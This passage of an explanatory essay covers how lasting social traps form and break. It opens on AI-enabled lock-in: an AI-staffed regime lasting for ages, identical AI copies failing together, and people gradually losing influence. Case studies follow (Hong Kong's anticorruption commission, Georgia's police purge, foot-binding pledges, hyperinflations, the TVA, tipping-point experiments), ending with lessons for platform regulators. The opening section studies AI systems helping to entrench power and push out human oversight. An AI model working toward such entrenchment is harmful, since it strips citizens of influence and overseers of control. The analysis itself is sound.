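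Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it would be technically possible for an institution with such AI to pursue the same goals for millions of years, if it were powerful enough to defend itself against outside threats. They do not predict that this will happen.

Forecasts of how long dictatorships will last shouldn't rely too heavily on history, because AI could remove some of the risks that ended past regimes. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance of ending each year, so that 13% of dictatorships last a century. If three-quarters of that risk comes from death, succession and disloyal staff, and AI eliminates that part, 61% last a century. A forecast based on past regimes would then greatly overestimate the chance that a dictatorship ends.

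But with the remaining risk of 0.5% a year, fewer than 1% of these regimes would survive for a thousand years. To have an even chance of surviving for a million years, a regime would need an annual risk of about one in 1.4 million. AI would have to eliminate almost every other cause of collapse, including those nobody has thought of.

### Competition, shocks and error

Mistakes are one such cause. Copies of an AI system can correct each other's random errors. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year, and they decide by majority vote, the chance that at least two go wrong is only about 0.03%. This works only if their errors are independent. If training gave all three the same flaw, the chance of failure stays close to 1%. De Marzo and colleagues show, using groups of 50 agents all running on one model, how identical systems can adopt the wrong position together.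 A regime that had replaced its human staff with AI would have no people left to notice such a mistake.

Competition could also bring down an entrenched regime if a rival with better technology or wiser policies overtakes it. Drago and Laine expect those who own capital when AI replaces labor to keep a permanent advantage, but Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from Beren Millidge: England's rich and powerful landed aristocrats lost ground to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

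However, competition may replace the people in charge without giving ordinary people more influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition is also one of the main reasons institutions hand decisions to AI. A government that gave power back to its citizens might fall behind a rival that did not. Finnveden and colleagues' scenario avoids competition only because they assume that one institution or alliance is strong enough to suppress it.

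A war, a financial crisis or a shortage of computer chips might interrupt the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and others for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. An interruption could make governments and companies need people again. Whether people regained their influence would depend on whether they still had the skills to do the work and the organizations to bargain over it. A short interruption might do little to restore those skills or organizations.

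### Slow institutions

AI may also change society too slowly for any of this to happen soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how quickly people and organizations change than by progress in AI. They see existing institutions as an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

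This is a strong objection to forecasts of a sudden loss of control, because a government can't replace its courts, army and tax offices as quickly as a company can release a new model, and citizens can use the delay to protect their rights. The objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is gradual. If AI reduced people's influence by 2% a year, they would still have about 82% of it after ten years but only 36% after fifty.

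Slow institutions can also preserve a bad situation, as when officials in a corrupt office keep taking bribes because everyone else does. The same delays that protect courts and elections today would hold back anyone who later tried to rebuild them. The timing of reform therefore matters, because citizens can change the rules more easily while governments still need their taxes, work and consent.

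## Which interventions have broken such traps?

Societies have escaped entrenched corruption, harmful customs and runaway inflation, sometimes within months. But an intervention breaks a trap only if the gain lasts after the intervention ends. If the gain needs permanent pressure, it may be just as valuable, but the pressure has changed the conditions rather than pushed society past a threshold. It is harder to tell whether most famous reforms broke a trap than whether a one-off gift of a cow did, because the reformers kept up at least some of the pressure.

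### Hong Kong's anticorruption commission

Until 1974, people in Hong Kong tacitly accepted corruption as a fact of life, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Corruption in Hong Kong* (1978). The colony's government had tried to stop it in 1948 by setting up an anticorruption branch and passing a law that let magistrates treat unexplained wealth as evidence of corruption. But the police, who were notoriously corrupt, carried out the investigations, as the historian Florence Mok explains.

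In 1973 a scandal exposed a senior police officer's part in organized bribery, and the next year the government created the Independent Commission Against Corruption. *Rules and Culture*, by the economist Paul Romer, describes how it differed from the earlier efforts. The commission answered directly to the governor and recruited civilians. It prosecuted officials, rewrote other departments' rules to leave fewer openings for bribes, and ran a large education campaign. People trusted its independence, so they reported more corruption to it.

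Nearly half of its investigations concerned the police, who came close to mutiny in late 1977. The governor then announced a partial amnesty for offenses committed before that year. An amnesty can help a group out of a bad equilibrium by removing a strong reason for officers with corrupt pasts to protect colleagues who could expose them. But it can also look like surrender, and reports from the public fell sharply after this one. *Concessions and Unyielding in Equilibrium Shift* defends the amnesty, arguing that what matters is a clear signal that the authorities are determined to end corruption.

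Hong Kong did well in the long run. In 1996 Transparency International, which ranks countries by how corrupt experts and businesspeople think they are, placed it 18th least corrupt of 54 places, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *What Happened to Hong Kong?*. Yeung (2025), in *The End of a Corruption-Free Era?*, gives a more recent rank of 12th out of 180 but asks whether the clean period is ending.

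Better pay for officials is one rival explanation. *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (2025) tests it with 41,540 complaints from the public between 1974 and 2019, which led to 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions. Another rival explanation is public opinion, which had begun to turn against corruption before the commission existed.

Enforcement in Hong Kong never stopped. Scott and Gong note in *Corruption in Hong Kong, 1842–1973* that the commission and a 1971 bribery law have been the cornerstones of the city's anti-corruption efforts ever since. It is therefore unclear whether the city has reached the point where, as in the earlier bribery example, honesty would last even after outside inspectors left.

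### Georgia's traffic police

Georgia tried a much faster reform. After a peaceful revolution in 2003, the new government wanted to clean up the traffic police, who stopped drivers mainly to collect bribes. According to the World Bank's *Fighting Corruption in Public Services* (2012), the reformers believed that honest recruits would soon give in to the corruption around them. So they dismissed all 16,000 traffic police at once in 2004 and built a new patrol force.

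The bribery example shows why replacing officials all at once could work where gradual hiring would fail. In that office, honesty has the higher payoff only when fewer than 40% of officials take bribes. If all 100 officials take bribes and the government replaces ten of them with honest recruits, each recruit gets a payoff of about 3 from staying honest and about 8 from taking bribes. Next year's ten recruits face the same choice. The government has to replace more than 60 officials at the same time to give honesty the higher payoff. Replacing everyone also removes the bad group reputation that, in Tirole's model, discourages newcomers from being honest.

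Some policymakers worried about road safety during the period without traffic police. The reformers decided the gap hardly mattered, because the old force had done nothing for safety.

Police bribery of motorists fell significantly within the year, according to a report published by Caucasian Knot. Osmanov's *Police Reform in Georgia* reports that Georgia rose in Transparency International's ranking from between 124th and 128th out of 133 countries in 2003 to 68th out of 178 in 2010. These rankings cover all kinds of corruption, so the police reform can explain only part of the rise.

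The gain also outlasted the government that achieved it. The reformers lost power in 2012, when Georgia scored 52 out of 100 on Transparency International's index. The score rose to 58 by 2018 and fell back to 53 by 2024, but this partial reversal did not bring corruption close to its 2003 level.

Georgia offers better evidence of an escape from a trap than Hong Kong does, because the mass dismissal happened only once. But other conditions changed permanently. The new officers earned far more than the old ones, and the government prosecuted people who offered bribes as well as those who took them. These changes might have made honesty the only stable state. The reforms also had weaknesses. U4's *Police reform in Georgia* (2010) describes improvised decisions after the interior minister abolished the agency coordinating the reforms. And police who no longer take bribes from drivers can still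 serve the private interests of whoever governs.

### Foot-binding and the marriage pledge

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, which crippled them. The custom then disappeared within a generation. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) explains both facts with the same theory. Families believed that a girl needed bound feet to attract a husband, so a family that stopped alone risked its daughter's chances of marrying, even if every family would have preferred the custom to end.

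Reformers explained the harm that foot-binding did and pointed out that the rest of the world did not practice it. They also formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10* quotes Mackie calling these associations the "pivotal innovation".

The pledge works because of the promise about sons. Suppose 30 families sign, each with one son and one daughter. Their 30 daughters now have 30 possible husbands who will marry only women with natural feet. The families therefore don't need most of China to change with them, only enough families for their children to marry one another. Once such a group exists, other families can see that girls with natural feet find husbands.

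Sidney Gamble's survey of Ding County, a rural area south of Beijing, found that 99% of girls born before 1890 had bound feet, while almost none of those born after 1919 did. Foot-binding did not return after the associations dissolved, so this case meets the standard better than almost any other.

Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, however, offer a serious rival explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). Drawing on interviews with elderly village women, they argue that footbinding kept young girls sitting still at work such as spinning, and that factory-made cloth then made this work worthless. If they are right, the custom ended because it had lost its economic purpose, and it would have died out without any pledges. The government's 1912 ban may also have helped.

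### Did the same theory fit genital cutting?

Mackie argued that pledges could also end female genital cutting, which many families likewise associate with marriage. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal had come up with the pledge independently. Mackie reports that the pledge succeeded in the village of Malicounda and that nearby villages then wrote their own. Aid organizations later put considerable money into such public declarations.

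Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested the theory behind these programs. If families cut their daughters mainly because others do, then in each community either nearly all families should cut or nearly none should. The researchers collected data in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They did not rely on interviews because parents might not answer truthfully. Families there decorate a girl's feet with henna when she is cut, often in the summer before she starts school, so the researchers could look for henna on new pupils.

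The study found that cutting rates varied widely between communities but were mostly intermediate, and that families that cut lived next door to families that did not, as Efferson told Quartz in *We don't really know what motivates families to circumcise their daughters*. This matched neither of the expected patterns. The University of Zurich's account of the study explains that a declaration in such a place might attract only the families that already wanted to stop. It would look like a success on the day without persuading anyone else.

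The findings are strong evidence against the simple version of the theory, in which each community has one norm, but they don't rule out every version. Neighbors may belong to different marriage circles, so a researcher who counts by village could mix several norms together, just as pooling different kinds of households can hide a poverty trap. Efferson acknowledges in the World Economic Forum's *What will it take to end FGM?* (2015) that pressure to conform may exist "to some extent". He also told Dewedar, a journalist at SciDev.Net, that the team did not test any interventions, so the study cannot show whether the Senegalese pledges worked.

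A society can also leave one bad norm and get stuck in another. In Somalia, families are moving from an extremely invasive form of female genital cutting to a milder one. Young and colleagues use a model in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* to show that the milder form could be a step toward ending the practice or could become the new permanent norm. The outcome depends on how heavily people penalize each choice and how much they prefer one to another.

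### How four hyperinflations ended

Expectations can change even faster than customs. In the 1920s, Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany had far worse inflation than that of the early 1980s, and it stopped almost overnight. *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (Sargent, 1982) used these cases to challenge the belief, then held by many economists, that inflation had a momentum of its own. They thought firms and workers expected prices to rise because prices had been rising, which made them rise further, and that ending inflation would therefore take years of high unemployment.

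In Austria, retail prices rose about 200-fold between January 1921 and September 1922. In late August 1922, the League of Nations began considering a rescue of Austria's finances. The currency stopped falling almost immediately, though nothing else had changed yet. The government was still printing money to cover its deficit, and it did not sign the rescue agreements until October. By December, prices were 13% lower than in September.

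The agreements justified people's confidence. Austria promised to create an independent central bank, which could lend to the government only against gold or foreign assets. It also agreed to dismiss 100,000 state employees and to let a commissioner from the League monitor its finances. It balanced its budget within two years. The amount of money in circulation rose more than sixfold between August 1922 and December 1924, yet prices stayed fairly stable, because gold, foreign assets and sound loans now backed the new money.

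Sargent argued that the inflation was never self-sustaining. People expected prices to rise because their governments were running huge deficits and seemed likely to continue. When governments convincingly changed course, people changed their expectations. On his account, the governments removed the cause of inflation rather than escaping a trap, though there was some feedback. In Germany, taxes lost much of their value between assessment and payment, so inflation enlarged the deficit that was driving it.

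Hyperinflation did not return to Austria after the League of Nations' commissioner left in 1926, but the independent central bank, a lasting change in the rules, remained.

Marshall Steinbaum, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, called Sargent's account "terrible history and questionable economics". Austria and Hungary received large international loans, and creditors eased the war reparations owed by Austria, Hungary and Germany, so a credible promise was not the only change. The number of Austrians receiving unemployment benefits also rose, from 8,700 in December 1921 to 167,000 in March 1923, before falling to 76,000 that November. Sargent could not determine how much of this was due to ending the inflation. *Why Stopping Inflation May Be Costly*, a companion chapter in the same volume, drew on fourteen historical episodes.

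### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority may be the best American example of a big push. The federal government created it in 1933 to modernize a 163-county region that was one of the poorest in the country. The Authority built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal. At their peak in the early 1950s, federal subsidies were worth about 10% of the average household's income. In 1959 Congress made the Authority's power system pay for itself, and the subsidies soon became negligible.

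In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, Kline and Moretti (2013) examined what happened next by comparing the Tennessee Valley with regions where Congress had considered creating similar authorities but never approved them.

| Extra employment growth per decade in the Tennessee Valley | 1940–1960 | 1960–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | about 10 to 12 percentage points | about 3 percentage points |
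| Agriculture | about 11 to 12 percentage points | about −13 to −16 percentage points |

The gains in agriculture disappeared after the subsidies ended, but manufacturing kept growing faster than elsewhere for another 40 years. The region seems to have crossed a threshold. Factories benefit from being near other factories, which attract skilled workers and suppliers, while farms gain little from being near other farms.

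Kline and Moretti then estimated the strength of that feedback and found it too weak to create a trap. A 10% increase in the density of manufacturing jobs raised demand for manufacturing workers by only about 4–5% a decade later. The slope of the transition curve is thus less than half, so more than half of a one-off gain would fade each decade. The effect was also about equally strong in counties with few factories and in those with many. There is therefore only one steady state, and Kline and Moretti conclude that the region will eventually return to it. The gains had lasted for decades partly because local taxpayers and electricity customers kept paying to maintain the dams and roads.

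Clustering jobs in one region can help that region without helping the country as a whole. The jobs that clustered in the Tennessee Valley would otherwise have clustered elsewhere, and the researchers estimate that losses in other regions offset the valley's gains from clustering. The program's benefits of at least $23.8 billion still exceeded its costs of $17.3 billion, but only because the dams and roads directly made workers more productive.

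### How many people does it take to change a norm?

Laboratory experiments avoid many of the problems with historical cases because researchers can repeat them under the same conditions. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups. The participants played the same kind of naming game as the AI agents in Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment, except that they played for money and had to name a pictured face. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different one.

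In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25–31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted the name. In one pair of groups, a single extra person in the minority made the difference between these two outcomes.

Chance encounters help to explain such a sharp change. Suppose people use whichever name they heard more often from their last 12 partners. If 15% of partners use the new name, a person has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of hearing it more often than the old one. If 25% do, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes it more likely that others will. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, for instance, it is higher when people have longer memories.

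The committed minority stayed until the end, so the experiment did not test whether the new name would have survived without them. It probably would have, since no name was better than another. De Marzo and colleagues ran this test, but on AI agents.

### When groups stay in a norm they dislike

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied a situation closer to a trap, in which a norm became bad for everyone. Their 1,020 students, mostly in groups of 20, repeatedly chose between blue and green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group adopted it. Then, one by one, the students began to earn more from green, until it was better for everyone. But when two paired students chose different colors, each paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the group choosing the other color.

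Let b be the extra reward for green, p the largest possible penalty and q the share of students who have switched. A student who switches meets someone still choosing blue with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q). A student who stays with blue meets someone choosing green with probability q and pays pq. Switching is better if

b > p(1 − q)² − pq² = p(1 − 2q),

which puts the threshold at q = ½(1 − b/p). If the reward is 40% of the largest penalty, 30% of the group must switch before the rest want to follow. If the reward is only 14% of it, the threshold is 43%.

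| Condition | Threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher reward | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students chose the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for early leaders | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
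| One poll of the group's preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The poll produced the most striking result. It was held once and changed nobody's rewards or penalties, but it got five of six groups out of a norm that no group in the baseline condition had escaped. The new norm was still in place at the end of the session, although sessions lasted less than 75 minutes.

Faster information about what other people were doing helped much less, and led to fewer attempts at change than in the baseline condition. Would-be leaders quickly saw that nearly everyone else was still choosing blue. Letting students set the penalty themselves also made things worse, because they chose heavy penalties that kept the group stuck.

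The same model correctly predicts which of Centola and colleagues' groups changed, so the two experiments support each other. But thresholds are less reliable when a choice signals political identity. In an experiment around the 2020 American election, Sönke Ehret and colleagues found that groups choosing between neutral labels moved quickly to a new norm after an intervention, but groups remained in costly disagreement when the same choices carried partisan images (*Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, 2022).

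### What the successes have in common

In the clearest escapes, the change reached enough people at the same time. Georgia replaced a whole police force, and the marriage pledge gathered enough families to make the promise safe. Change doesn't always have to happen all at once, since Hong Kong's commission worked over two decades. Hong Kong, like Austria, relied instead on people believing that the new rules would last. An outside body with real power gave them a reason to believe it, the commission in Hong Kong and the League of Nations in Austria.

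People also needed to see an alternative work. Girls with natural feet found husbands, and Georgian drivers met officers who refused bribes. Even in the laboratory, students in the poll condition needed to learn that most of their group wanted green.

However, famous successes are a selected sample. Suppose 100 governments set up anticorruption agencies and only five succeed, all of them independent. Looking only at the successes would make independence seem decisive, even if 60 of the failed agencies were also independent and an independent agency therefore had only about an 8% chance of success. *It takes a whole society* (2022) argues that an agency like Hong Kong's usually accomplishes little without broad social support, which is a reason to expect many such failures. The experiments are more informative about success rates because the researchers reported the groups that failed to change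 as well as those that changed.

### What could a regulator of AI systems copy?

Making a change for everyone at once is the easiest feature to copy. A platform can change every user's feed on the same day, which is far simpler than replacing 16,000 police officers. But if only one company has to change, users and advertisers may move to its rivals, so a regulator would probably need to set a common date for all the large platforms. Even a rule that applies to everyone can fail to change their behavior at the same time, as teenagers' continued use of social media under Australia's age limit shows.

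Credibility is harder to establish. If a company makes its feed less hostile for a month, politicians and activists have little reason to change how they post, because they expect the old feed to return. This is Sargent's distinction between an isolated action and a new policy. A binding rule with a published standard would be more convincing than a promise from the company, which could change its ranking again at any time. Hong Kong's failed effort of 1948 suggests that companies shouldn't investigate themselves. Outside auditors would need access to the ranking system and the power to act on what they find.

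A regulator could copy the poll cheaply. Andreoni and colleagues' results suggest that it should publish what people want rather than what they do. Telling students that nearly all their classmates use TikTok may discourage them from leaving, while telling them that more than half would prefer a world without it might encourage them to leave. Ehret and colleagues' findings suggest this approach would work less well for partisan behavior, such as hostile political posting.

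Some systems are also easier to switch off than others. Georgia could do without traffic police for a while because they had done nothing useful, and a platform can switch to a chronological feed. But if a company's staff can no longer do the work its AI agents do, it would need replacements ready before removing all the agents at once.

The biggest unknown is how large a push is needed, because nobody has measured a threshold on a real platform. A regulator could learn more from the region-by-region trial described earlier, in which a platform changes its ranking and later restores the old one in some places. If hostility stayed low in those places, a temporary rule would be enough. If it rose again, the rule would have to be permanent, and the regulator could reinstate it before much of the gain was lost.
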